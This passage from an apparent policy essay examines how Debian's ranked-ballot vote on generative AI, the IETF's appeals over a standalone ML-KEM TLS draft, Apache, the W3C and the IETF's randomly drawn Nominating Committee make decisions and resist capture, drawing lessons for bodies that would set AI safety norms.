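| 3 | Reject language models as far as practical, and forbid AI-drafted messages in the Code of Conduct | 176–230 | 127–272 |
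| 4 | Accept them in Debian's own work, with marking | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI tools, and apply the usual standards | 281–126 | – |
| 6 | Discourage AI use but leave the choice to contributors | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7 | Disallow AI output in direct contributions, but let people use AI for research and analysis | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8 | Discourage AI use because of the damage to the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |

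All eight texts easily reached quorum. Options 1 and 3 then dropped out because too many voters preferred "None of the above". Option 1 needed support from 301 of the 401 people who expressed a preference about it.

Option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", defeated each of the other five texts, so it was the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Schwartz set. Option 2 came closest to defeating it. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) also gives the comparisons among the losing texts. They ranked in the order 2, 6, 4, 8, 7, and each defeated all those after it, so there were no cycles.

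Under the winning text, contributors must understand, review and test AI output before they submit it. Debian encourages but does not require them to disclose AI use. People who plan automated changes to many packages should discuss them beforehand, and a human must remain accountable for the process. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that reviewers can still judge a submission only by its code.

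If each person could vote for only one option, the texts that permitted AI would have taken support from one another. In *Optimistic take on AI*, Mahinovs (2026) thought that Option 4 was the same as Option 2, only shorter, and Verhelst could not see why their proposers had not merged them. Debian's method lets a voter rank both near the top, so adding a near-copy of a text doesn't split its support.

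Long ballots tire voters. Verhelst had argued during the 2022 reform that a vote should include every relevant option so that nobody could question the result afterwards, but he still found this ballot convoluted (grep.be, *Programming and GR 2026 002*, 2026). Nussbaum offered voters a comparison page, *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), produced with a language model's help and carrying a warning about possible errors. The page turned a voter's preferred order into a ballot, but voters who wanted to rank options equally had to edit the ballot by hand. Some people may therefore have expressed preferences they did not have, in a vote where Option 2 beat Option 6 by only 178 to 173.

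In all, 425 developers voted, or 41 per cent. Debian's system also rejected 61 ballots as faulty, most of them because the software mishandled an invisible character.

### What a different ballot might have done

Six of the eight texts beat "None of the above", so any of them would have passed a yes-or-no vote on its own if voters had kept to the same rankings. Option 7, which disallows AI output in direct contributions, and Option 5, which permits it, both had a majority even though they are incompatible. At least 69 people must have ranked both above "None of the above", because the two groups of supporters add up to more than the 425 people who voted.

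A developer who controlled the ballot could therefore have taken Debian in either direction and cited a majority. The right to add rival texts prevented this. Supporters of Option 7 could put it to the vote, but they couldn't stop voters from comparing it with Option 5, which won by 251 to 139.

This does not prove that Option 7 would have passed alone. Its margin over "None of the above" was 21 votes, so it would have disappeared if eleven supporters had changed their minds. Some voters may have ranked the options tactically. Someone who preferred Option 5 but could accept Option 7 might have ranked Option 7 below "None of the above" to help eliminate it at the first step, in which case its real support was higher than 213.

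The error could also run the other way. A voter who expected a more permissive text to win could rank Option 7 above "None of the above" without much thought, but might have considered it more carefully if it had been the only proposal on the ballot. Rejecting Option 7 in a separate vote would have left the existing rules in place, and Hertzog thought Option 5 was more or less the same as those rules. A separate vote might also have drawn different people.

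The choice of options on the ballot also affected the result on disclosure. Without Option 5, Option 2 would have beaten Option 6 by five votes, and Debian would now be telling contributors that they should disclose substantial AI assistance. The number of seconds an option had did not predict its result well. Option 8 had seventeen, including the project leader, who would have held the casting vote, but it defeated only one of the other five surviving texts.

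The proposers also had some choice over the majority they needed. Options 1, 3 and 7 would all have kept AI output out of much of Debian's work, but only Option 1 needed a three-to-one majority, because it alone would have changed the Social Contract. The supermajority rule therefore makes the Social Contract hard to amend, but a policy on the same subject can pass with a smaller majority if it leaves that document unchanged. A body that wants a safety limit to be hard to weaken should require the larger majority for any weakening, whichever document contains the change.

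### Living with the result

According to a note in the constitution, voters who rank an option below "None of the above" find it unacceptable. By that measure, 126 people, nearly a third of those who expressed a preference, found the winning text unacceptable. Hertzog ranked it below four other texts but above "None of the above".

Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded four of the texts that opposed or discouraged AI use, resigned from Debian over the result. *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), a post on a hostile personal blog, reproduces his message. It also quotes Nussbaum, who regretted that the winning text did not acknowledge all the legitimate concerns about AI, including its effects on the environment and copyright.

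Joey Hess, who left Debian twelve years ago, raised a more technical objection. In *Debian and the sirens* (2026), he recalls writing a tool that removed most of the repetitive code that packages used to need. He fears that developers who can have a language model write such code will stop trying to eliminate it, and that Debian's overgrown rules will never shrink. An IETF working group would have had to answer this objection, but in Debian it could have affected the result only by changing how voters ranked the options. Hess had no vote, and he published the post only after voting had closed.

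Debian's method requires about three weeks of public argument before a vote, and many of the objections were on the ballot, but nobody had to reply to them. That is a serious gap for a safety norm, because the one person who has noticed that a test doesn't work may be in the minority.

### Who would vote on AI safety?

Debian can decide by vote because it controls who may vote, and developers can overrule the leader's delegates on whom to admit. Each ballot must carry a digital signature that matches a key on Debian's list. Someone who recruits a hundred colleagues to support a proposal gains no votes unless Debian admits them first. The developers who vote also do the project's work and have to live with the rules they choose.

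AI safety has no group like this. The companies that train the largest models would be easy to list as voters, but the norms are meant to restrain them, and a handful of competitors could vote for the weakest text. The companies' employees might be more independent, especially with secret ballots, but a company could gain votes by hiring, and the public would have no vote.

The closest equivalent to Debian's register of voters would be a register of people who test and study AI systems. Applicants could qualify by showing their work, as new Debian developers do. However, many of these people work for AI companies or depend on their money, so whoever ran the register could decide a close vote by choosing whom to admit. Debian faces this risk too, but a volunteer has much less to gain from adding allies to its register than a company facing an expensive safety rule would have from adding them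 to this one.

National standards bodies already vote on European AI standards, and they have a better claim to speak for the public than any professional register. But they vote at the end of the process, on a single draft that they can approve or reject. A ranked ballot would suit them well. If a minority of them could put a rival version of a disputed clause on the ballot, the drafting committee would lose some of the power it gets from offering only one.

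Legislators could also commission a jury of citizens chosen by lot to rank a few texts after hearing from their authors and critics. The jurors would be closer to the people who bear the risk, and 50 of them might read the texts more carefully than 50,000 voters would. Experts would still need to write the options, but some outsiders should be able to add one the experts had left out.

All of these also have difficulty meeting Scharpf's condition for majority voting, that the majority cares about the minority's welfare. Debian's developers mostly share a purpose, yet one of them left over this vote. An AI company and the people who live near a laboratory that its model could help sabotage are not much of a community.

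### Ranked ballots in an expert panel

A small panel can use the method without a wider electorate, as Debian's Technical Committee does, with a quorum of two and a casting vote for its chair. The committee leaves design work to others and chooses among solutions that people have already discussed. Its members' votes are public, while ordinary developers' votes are secret. That seems right, since people need to be able to hold committee members to account, whereas a developer votes only for herself.

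The details of voting rules matter more when few people vote. The committee needs a three-to-one majority to overrule a developer. A faulty definition adopted in 2003 required more than that ratio, so it took four members to outvote one. Debian proposed a correction in 2015, and under the present constitution exactly three to one is enough.

Nine independent experts might have to decide how soon a company must report a dangerous failure of its model. If their chair holds a yes-or-no vote on 72 hours, it may pass only because the alternative is no deadline. If the experts instead rank 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, the chair loses that advantage, and the published rankings show whether the losing side could have accepted the result. When the options lie on a scale like this and each expert prefers deadlines closer to her own ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the middle expert's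 choice wins. An expert gains nothing by exaggerating her position to pull the others towards her.

On less orderly questions, one insincere ranking among nine could create a circle or decide its outcome, so each expert should publish a ranking and reasons. The panel would also have to answer objections before voting, as an IETF group must, because counting the rankings does not address them.

An AI safety panel also needs a different "none of the above" option. In Debian, that option leaves things as they were, which does little harm. For the panel, it should mean a fallback rule set by law, strict enough that companies would prefer a well-designed rule.

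With those changes, ranked ballots would work well for expert panels and for standards bodies whose members already vote. The results would get their authority from whoever appointed the voters, so a legislature or regulator would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

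## Objections and appeals: the dispute over ML-KEM

Counting votes doesn't answer anyone's argument, and a chair who weighs the arguments can misjudge them. The IETF lets people appeal when they think a chair has done so. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein spent more than a year using appeals to oppose a proposal for TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites.

### The appeal ladder

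Anyone may appeal, including people who have never taken part in the working group. Bradner's 1996 rulebook allows a person to appeal on the grounds that the group did not properly consider their views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger its work. They must first raise the matter with the group's chairs. If that doesn't settle it, they can go to the area director, then the steering group, and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of about a dozen engineers who look after the internet's long-term design.

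Anyone who appeals must do so within two months of the decision becoming public. The people who hear the appeal may choose their own procedure and have no fixed deadline. They must decide within a "reasonable" time. According to a note in the rules, this is deliberately vague because quick rulings might prevent real agreement.

The remedies are modest. The board can annul a steering group decision, which puts things back where they were, but it can't decide in the group's place. The rules don't stop work on a text while an appeal is pending. The trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, hear appeals only on the claim that the rules themselves are unfair.

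### One lock or two

Before a browser and a website can encrypt anything, they have to agree on a secret key while others may be listening. For years they mostly used elliptic-curve methods such as X25519, which Bernstein designed. A large enough quantum computer could work out the key from the messages the browser and website exchange. Nobody is known to have such a computer, but an eavesdropper can store today's traffic and decrypt it once one is available.

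ML-KEM is a newer method that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. NIST approved it in August 2024 after a multi-year public competition. An IETF standard, Kwiatkowski's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, combines it with an elliptic-curve method in what engineers call a hybrid, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. The disputed draft, Connolly's *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (2026), describes how to use ML-KEM alone.

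Opponents argue that the elliptic-curve half protects users if ML-KEM is broken and adds little data, 32 bytes on top of the 1,184 that a browser sends for the middle size of ML-KEM. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, cites SIKE, an earlier quantum-resistant method that an experiment used on tens of millions of real TLS connections. Researchers later broke SIKE, and one attack on a larger version takes 11 seconds. The users kept ordinary protection only because the experiment had paired SIKE with an elliptic-curve method. *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange* (2026), an Internet-Draft, calls a move from hybrids to ML-KEM alone a security regression, unless quantum computers can already break elliptic curves.

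Supporters of ML-KEM alone point out that some governments' purchasing rules call for it, including the US National Security Agency's rules for national security systems. It already has official code numbers and some software support. Supporters mostly don't claim that it is safer. John Mattsson of Ericsson wanted the smallest version because its 800 bytes let a browser's opening message fit in one network packet, and some older equipment drops connections that need two. He admitted that a hybrid using the smallest version, at 832 bytes, would fit too, but he expected that hybrid to take several years to reach widely used software. Others argued that one method is simpler than two and that elliptic curves will add little once quantum computers arrive.

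### Fourteen months on the ladder

On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt the draft, and two weeks later they declared consensus for adoption. Deirdre Connolly, the draft's author, is one of the three chairs, so the other two, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, made the decision. Bernstein objected the same day. The chairs stood by their finding and told him he could appeal.

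In June Bernstein emailed the two security area directors a link to his complaint. The complaint included a paragraph denying that the IETF could post modified versions of what he wrote, although IETF rules give it that right over anything people send to its lists. Paul Wouters, the director responsible for the TLS group, refused to process the complaint. Wouters also objected to Bernstein's email filter, which let strangers' messages through only after they agreed that they might have to pay $250.

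Bernstein appealed to the steering group (the IESG) on 12 August. The IESG answered on 1 October in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). It held that the filter was no reason to refuse a complaint, but that Wouters could insist on settling the paragraph about rights first. It denied the appeal and gave Bernstein fourteen days to start again with the area directors. He deleted the paragraph and refiled on 6 October. Wouters rejected the complaint the next day because it did not follow a format the IESG had set out in a statement dated 1 October. Bernstein wrote that he could find no announcement of the statement from before he filed.

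He appealed again, and this time the IESG (2025) picked out one question for Wouters to answer, whether the chairs had been right to find rough consensus. Wouters replied within hours of the IESG's email that he agreed with the chairs. He reported that 30 people had taken part in the adoption call, with 23 in favour, six against and one undecided.

Bernstein could have saved months by deleting one paragraph in June. But the steering group had also said that Wouters was entitled to disregard the paragraph and consider the complaint, as the group itself did when similar wording appeared in the second appeal. Nobody above the chairs published a reasoned answer for six and a half months, although Wouters could have settled the question in a day.

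In January 2026 Bernstein took the question back to the steering group. Danyliw (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, accepted the appeal on the group's behalf, but the group declined to overturn the finding. Bernstein appealed to the IAB in April, and the board denied the appeal on 30 June. It did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion, but it observed that Wouters's first account of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record". In 2025 Wouters had reported 67 responses, more than twice the number of people he later counted.

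Opponents of the draft began quoting the board's remark in the working group, and the board published a clarification saying that it had neither found bad faith nor concluded that consensus was absent. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) reproduces the clarification.

### Three last calls

The draft kept moving while Bernstein appealed.

| Call | Dates | What the chairs found | Count |
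|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1–15 April 2025 | Consensus to adopt | 23 for, 6 against, 1 undecided, according to Wouters |
| First last call | 5–26 November 2025 | No consensus to publish the text as it stood | None published |
| Second last call | 12–27 February 2026 | No finding; they asked the author for changes | 21 for, 22 against, according to Bernstein |
| Third last call | 24 June–8 July 2026 | Rough consensus to publish | "Roughly 7/10" in favour, among participants the chairs selected |

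After the first working group last call, Salowey (2025) reported in *WG Last Call* that the largest group wanted to publish the draft unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group opposed publishing it at all. The main complaint was that the draft did not discuss why people might prefer a hybrid. Connolly added text on this, and the next round, announced in *WG Last Call* (2026), was mainly meant to check whether the new text satisfied the people who had asked for it.

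The chairs did not respond until 23 March, when they listed points for the author to fix without saying how many people had opposed publication outright. Bernstein counted 22 people against and 21 in favour from the messages. At least one of the 22, Mattsson, would have accepted the draft with some passages removed, but Bernstein judged that small edits could not meet the objections of about 20 of them. An even split falls short of rough consensus under Bradner's 1998 guidelines. For Resnick, the split does not settle the question, because the chairs have to ask whether the group has answered the objections, however many people raise them. The TLS chairs wrote only that the author had to address the listed points before they could tell whether the group had rough consensus.

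During the third last call, Andrew Lee (2026) urged people on a cryptography mailing list to write in against the draft and linked to instructions on Bernstein's website. On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that more people had supported publication than opposed it, but Salowey wrote that raw counts alone did not settle the matter. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already been taking part or had demonstrated expertise.

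Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method the chairs had used to weigh the replies. She had questioned the case for the draft in February, so she was not a neutral observer. Salowey replied the next day that the emails were public, that no particular threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs did not intend to release further analysis.

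On 28 July the chairs asked the steering group (IESG) to publish the draft as an informational RFC, which is not a standard. Two days later the IESG opened a last call to the whole IETF, with comments due by 13 August, and said it planned to decide in the next few weeks. Earlier in July the IESG had approved a companion document, on using the post-quantum signature method ML-DSA in TLS, with the same status.

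### Whether the objectors got an answer

Resnick's test requires an answer to each objection, and Wouters's November 2025 evaluation addressed the main ones. He wrote that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that hybrids add some complexity, and that the method came from an open international competition and was not one government's choice. He also thought publishing the draft would let the IETF attach warnings to something people were going to use anyway.

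One of Wouters's replies was weak. He found it odd to call for an immediate move to post-quantum methods while arguing that they might contain basic flaws, but hybrids are meant for people who hold both views. He also attributed much of the opposition to personal opinions about risk, which is fair, but the supporters' confidence in ML-KEM is also an opinion about risk. Bernstein complained that Wouters never said what he meant by consensus and didn't make clear which of the complaint's points he was answering in each passage.

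Some sceptics accepted the adoption decision. In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Nico Williams was not keen on using ML-KEM alone but thought the chairs had called the consensus correctly, and not only because about three-quarters of the participants agreed. Williams (2026) later reminded opponents that he had argued against adoption, and said that wanting a different result from that call did not entitle them to hold up publication.

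The last calls changed the text more than the appeals did. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for a formal analysis, wrote that the eighth version resolved his technical objections. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM can expose raw output from a device's random-number generator to the other side, and the ninth version includes a warning about this. But the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote on 6 July that the group had addressed none of her concerns, and Nadim Kobeissi, who had asked the chairs to treat his objection as blocking, still opposed publication.

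Ivezic thinks the working group reached a defensible answer, but that chairs who publish a fraction ought to show how they got it. That seems right. The chairs had a good reason to discount recruits. One post in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* argued that they could ignore dozens of people who turned up in July only to object, and Resnick's example of a hundred recruited supporters also favors discounting recruits. But the chair in Resnick's example ignores the numbers altogether, while the TLS chairs decided whose views to count and then reported a proportion, so nobody else can check whom they left out. If their figure is right, they also overruled about three in ten of the people they considered qualified, without publishing why each of the main objections failed.

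### Moderating the main objector

On 17 October 2025, two days after Bernstein's second appeal to the steering group, the TLS chairs announced that they would moderate his posts for 30 days because of disruptive behaviour. They had consulted the area director first. Under moderation, someone has to approve a person's messages before they reach the list. The chairs took a similar step in November, citing a steering-group statement about the copyright notices he attached to his emails.

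The chairs had a case. The notices claimed back rights that everyone else grants the IETF by taking part. In April, a participant signing as Mike (2026) wrote in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* that Bernstein's latest PDF also broke the rules, and asked the chairs to mute the thread. Filippo Valsorda supported publication partly to stop the argument from using up the group's time. Volunteers who cannot keep up with a mailing list leave it, and the chairs then judge consensus among the most persistent participants.

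However, the chairs who restricted Bernstein were the people whose decision he was appealing, and the director they consulted had twice refused his complaint that month. The first last call also opened while he was under moderation. About a dozen of his messages appear in its discussion, so the chairs did not shut him out. But an objector who needs his opponents' approval for each message may reasonably wonder how fairly they will treat it. It would have been better for someone with no part in the disputed decision to set the limits. That person could have capped the number of messages while guaranteeing that one full statement of his objections reached everyone.

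### Who checked the chairs

Area directors choose working-group chairs and work closely with them. Wouters had also taken a position before he had an appeal to judge. In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, he told Bernstein how he would reply to an appeal, including the words "Your appeal is denied". The steering group later described his early comments as an attempt to save Bernstein time.

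Wouters took no part when the steering group considered the two appeals in 2025. But the second appeal ended with the group asking him to investigate the finding he had defended in April. The steering group could argue that the rules send disputes to the responsible director first, and that both it and the IAB could review his answer. By the summer of 2026 a different director was responsible for the TLS group.

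The IAB was the most independent reviewer, and it identified the error in Wouters's first account. But on the consensus finding, it asked only whether the chairs had stayed within their discretion. Chairs have wide discretion over rough consensus, so that test is easy to pass. The security review in the IETF-wide last call did not provide a fuller check either. Melnikov (2026), in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, marked the draft "Ready" but explained that he was not a cryptographer and that judging the working group's consensus was not part of his job.

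Bernstein also objected that directors discussed his complaints in private. The steering group answered that private discussion lets people speak frankly and change their minds, and that it publishes its decisions and the reasons for them. Many courts deliberate in private for the same reason, and this was probably the weakest of his procedural complaints.

### What the letter N means

The IETF keeps public registries of the code numbers that TLS software uses, with a "Recommended" column that contains a Y, an N or a D. Y means that the IETF recommends the item, and D means that it discourages it. N means only that the IETF has made no statement about whether the item is suitable, though people often read it as "not recommended". The draft gives standalone ML-KEM an N. When the IESG approved the hybrid document in February 2026, there was no consensus on recommending any of its three combinations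 either, but the most widely used one now has a Y.

Because of the N, several people thought publication would do little harm. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that the document would only tell those who choose to use ML-KEM alone how to do it. Melnikov raised no concerns, citing the N and the document's informational status. A post in the same discussion noted that the IETF cannot enforce its documents and advised opponents not to implement this one.

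That advice works for a browser maker but not for a patient logging in to a hospital's website, because her browser and the hospital's server choose the method without asking her. Lange expected readers to treat an RFC as the IETF's endorsement regardless of the registry entry. During the second last call, a participant from Canada's Cyber Centre had written that the agency planned to include standalone ML-KEM in its TLS guidance, and Lange took this as proof that the harm was not hypothetical.

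The draft's ninth version quotes the official definition of N, so a careful reader will not mistake the N for approval. Opponents might prefer a D, but that would imply a consensus against the method, which the IETF does not have. A plain statement on the first page that the group disagreed about whether anyone should use ML-KEM alone would be more accurate than either letter. It would be awkward alongside the standard sentence on IETF standards, such as the hybrid one, that the document represents the consensus of the IETF community.

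### Apache's veto and the W3C's vote

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, gives individual objectors more power than the IETF does. In most of its projects, a single "−1" from someone with a binding vote blocks a change to the code. The objector must give a technical reason, or the veto has no effect. The majority cannot override a valid veto, so it has to persuade the objector to withdraw it or write the change differently. Vetoes do not apply to procedural questions or releases. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against.

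This suits code because a blocked change leaves a working program in place. If a committee had no safety norm yet and one member could veto the first draft, a company that wanted no norm could block it with just one seat and a plausible technical argument.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) lets people register a "formal objection" to a specification, preferably with technical arguments and a proposed remedy. For many years its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, decided whether to uphold these objections. In 2017 he ruled on objections to Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets a web page play films protected against copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had objected that US law can punish people who bypass such protection, even to look for security flaws. It asked W3C members to promise not to use that law against researchers.

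Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July. One of his reasons was that companies would use copy protection on the web whatever the W3C did, much as supporters of the ML-KEM draft argue that the code numbers already exist. The EFF and its allies gathered enough support to force a vote of the member organisations, the first such appeal in the W3C's history. The members backed him 108 to 57, with 20 abstaining. The W3C published the specification in September, and the EFF resigned.

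About 35 per cent of those who took a side voted against the specification, close to the share the TLS chairs overruled in 2026. The W3C published the totals, so outsiders could see how divided its members were, but not how each member voted. The EFF did not get an answer from the vote either. The voters were organisations that pay to belong, and some of them sold films or browsers. Since 2023, a council drawn mostly from two elected W3C bodies has ruled on formal objections and must explain its decisions in writing.

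### Appeals against a safety norm

Suppose a committee adopts a test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks, and a researcher objects that the test gives the model only an hour. The committee could answer in writing that longer runs cost too much and rank models in the same order. Anyone with access to the models could then check whether the ranking stays the same. Written answers like this would work well for AI standards, and they need not take long. Wouters covered the main arguments on ML-KEM in one email, after a discussion of roughly ninety messages. A committee that receives thousands of comments, many drafted by chatbots, can answer each distinct argument once and ask people to point out any it missed.

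The committee should also publish its reasons for finding agreement. The TLS dispute suggests that if it plans to give some participants more weight, it should say whom and why before it asks for comments. Otherwise, people who lose will suspect that it chose the group to suit the result, and the committee will have no good way to prove them wrong.

The appeal body needs the most changes. An AI developer can release several new models in the fourteen months that Bernstein spent in the appeals process, so an appeal body for safety norms should have a deadline of perhaps sixty days. Its members should have taken no part in the original decision, and it should have the power to send a text back. It should also judge whether the committee answered the objection well, which the IAB largely left to the chairs. It should hear researchers and members of the public as well as companies.

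Companies might use such appeals to delay a rule they dislike. To discourage this, a safety norm could stay in force until the appeal body rules, much as the IETF usually carries on with its work while an appeal is pending. But when an appellant argues that the norm is too weak, a developer could release a dangerous model before the ruling. The body should then be able to impose a stricter interim rule if the appellant shows good evidence of serious danger.

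The "Recommended" column would transfer least well. Publishing a disputed format for incident reports with an N beside it would do no harm. But a company that passed a disputed test of dangerous capabilities could advertise that it had met a published standard, and few customers would look up the letter. A standards body could still publish the test for researchers to study, provided the first page describes the dispute and regulators do not accept a pass as proof of compliance.

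## Who takes part and who picks the leaders: resisting capture

At the IETF, the area directors choose the working-group chairs and are the first people outside the group to hear appeals against a chair's decisions. A company that could decide who became an area director could usually get its way without winning the technical argument.

A company that wants to control a norm-setting body can buy a seat where decisions are made, supply most of the people who do the work, or influence a text while hiding its aims. A safeguard against one of these methods may do nothing against the others.

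### Seats that members pay for

Bucknall and colleagues compared the board seats that membership fees buy at the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with those at two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular toolkit for building neural networks.

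| Board seats for | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each | One each | One each |
| Gold members | One between them | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Two elected programmers and the chairs of two technical bodies | One for associate members, one for the technical council |

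All three funds sell seats, but the other two also reserve some for people who did not pay for the top tier. The CNCF has a separate advisory body for companies that use its software, and companies that sell the software cannot join it.

The Agentic AI Foundation's charter allows no more than eight platinum members. The same eight companies have held those places since the launch, so a ninth could not buy one. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which donated the original projects, can each veto raising the cap, changing the charter, adopting a new policy or adding another project. Bucknall and colleagues found no such cap or veto in the other funds.

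MCP's leadership is just as hard to change. Only the two lead maintainers may propose amendments to how the project governs itself, and nobody can remove them. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can vote that person out.

A dispute in April 2026 shows why users of MCP might care who picks its leaders. OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes a command from a configuration file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who can alter the file may be able to run any program. One proposed fix would have let applications launch only verified servers, the small programs that give AI agents access to tools. Existing servers started by such commands would not have launched until their authors did some extra work. Anthropic answered that MCP assumes the file is trustworthy and that application developers have to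 protect it. Anthropic may well have been right, but developers who disagreed still had to bear the risk and had no say in choosing the people who run MCP.

When the gold members elected their one representative, however, the chair of the foundation's governing board said this strengthened "the foundation's commitment to inclusive, community-driven governance". A better defence of the arrangement is that a protocol growing this fast needs a few people with a consistent design in mind, who could also push through security measures that a large committee would argue over. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this argument and do not claim that anyone has abused the arrangement. But only the three-year veto has an end date, and the lead maintainers would have to propose any cut in their own powers over MCP.

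### Supplying most of the labour

Companies cannot buy seats at the IETF, but they gain influence there by paying employees to write drafts and follow mailing lists. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) mapped who emailed whom and who wrote together. The top tenth of participants sent almost 44 per cent of the emails and came from a relatively small group of organisations, although influence had become somewhat more spread out over time.

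A few people do much of the work in most volunteer projects, but that concentration is not in itself capture. The IETF would gain nothing if its most productive authors wrote less. The worry is that a handful of employers end up deciding which problems get attention, even if nobody cheats. A company that makes routers will assign its engineers to its customers' problems, and a charity with two technical staff can't spare one to follow a mailing list for three years.

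The people who volunteer for the committee that picks the IETF's leaders give a rough idea of who these employers are. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people, about 40 per cent of whom worked for four makers of network equipment: Huawei (30), Cisco (20), Nokia (15) and Juniper (12).

### Ten names drawn by lot

The IETF has no membership list, so it cannot hold elections. Instead, it draws ten people at random each year to form a Nominating Committee, which chooses the leaders. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) sets out the committee's rules.

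The president of the Internet Society appoints a chair, who runs the committee but does not vote on candidates. The ten voting members interview nominees, ask the community for comments and pick one candidate for each open post. Another body must then confirm the choice. The IAB reviews candidates for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees review candidates for the IAB. Either body can reject a candidate but cannot name a replacement. Steering group and IAB members serve two-year terms, and about half the posts come up each year. According to the slides *NomCom 2026–2027* (IETF, 2026), the current committee is filling seven posts on the steering group, six on the IAB and one on the IETF Trust, which holds the organisation's intellectual property.

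Sitting leaders cannot be voting members of the committee, and its members cannot take any post the committee fills. These rules prevent the most obvious bargains.

*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) gives three ways to qualify for the committee: attending three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online; serving as a working group's chair or secretary in the past three years; or writing or editing at least two RFCs in the past five years. Many more people qualify than volunteer. Salz (2023), in *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment*, counted 1,438 eligible people for the 2022 draw, of whom 266 volunteered, a record at the time. The 2026 draw had 168 volunteers.

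The IETF uses a method that *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) designed so that people who distrust the chair can check the draw. In July 2026 the chair published a numbered list of the volunteers. In *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (Mishra, 2026), the chair then named four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, and specified which of their draws would supply the randomness.

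After the lotteries, the chair joined their numbers into one line of text and put it through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a long and apparently random number. Dividing that number by 168 and taking the remainder gave the 21st name on the list, an engineer at Telefónica. The chair then removed that name, changed the input slightly, hashed it again and divided the new number by 167, repeating these steps for each further pick. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can repeat the calculation.

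The list of volunteers has to be final before the lottery results come out. Adding or removing a name changes the length of the list and can change every later selection, so someone who knew the winning numbers could work out which correction would help a friend. In 2025 the first schedule let some results arrive while people could still challenge the list. The chair moved the lottery dates after readers commented on the timing, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025). Eastlake advises leaving a doubtful name on the list and skipping it if it is drawn.

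### What the employer limit does

No more than two of the ten voting members may have the same main employer. Suppose that 100 people volunteer and 30 of them work for one firm. Without a limit, the chance that the firm gets exactly *k* of the ten seats is

C(30, *k*) × C(70, 10 − *k*) ÷ C(100, 10)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people out of *a*. Adding up the cases, the firm gets three or more seats about 63 per cent of the time and a majority of six or more about 4 per cent of the time. With the limit it can never have more than two, and it gets both of them about 86 per cent of the time.

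The IETF holds a draw every year, so a firm with that share of the volunteers, and a 4 per cent chance of a majority each time, could expect a majority about once in 25 years through luck alone. A firm that recruited volunteers on purpose could expect one more often. Duke calculates that, with no limit on members from one organisation, an attacker would need 365 volunteers of its own against 300 legitimate ones to have an even chance of a majority. With the limit, at least three organisations would have to work together.

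The rule made a difference in 2026. Four of the first ten names drawn belonged to Huawei employees, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026). The chair passed over two of them and then a fifth Huawei employee, so it took thirteen names to fill the committee. Huawei ended up with two seats, and Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE got one each. The rule kept one employer from dominating the committee, but it still let companies that make network equipment take six of the ten seats.

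It also depends on honesty, because volunteers state their own affiliation. Duke notes that the IETF does not routinely check it, although publishing the list lets others spot a false claim. The rules deliberately leave "affiliation" undefined and rely on participants to act in good faith. Three people on the 2025 list gave their employer as Futurewei, Huawei's research company in the United States, and the rules do not specify whether the two companies count as one employer. Someone who volunteers as "self" may have a single large client. A member who changes jobs keeps the seat, even if that gives one company three seats.

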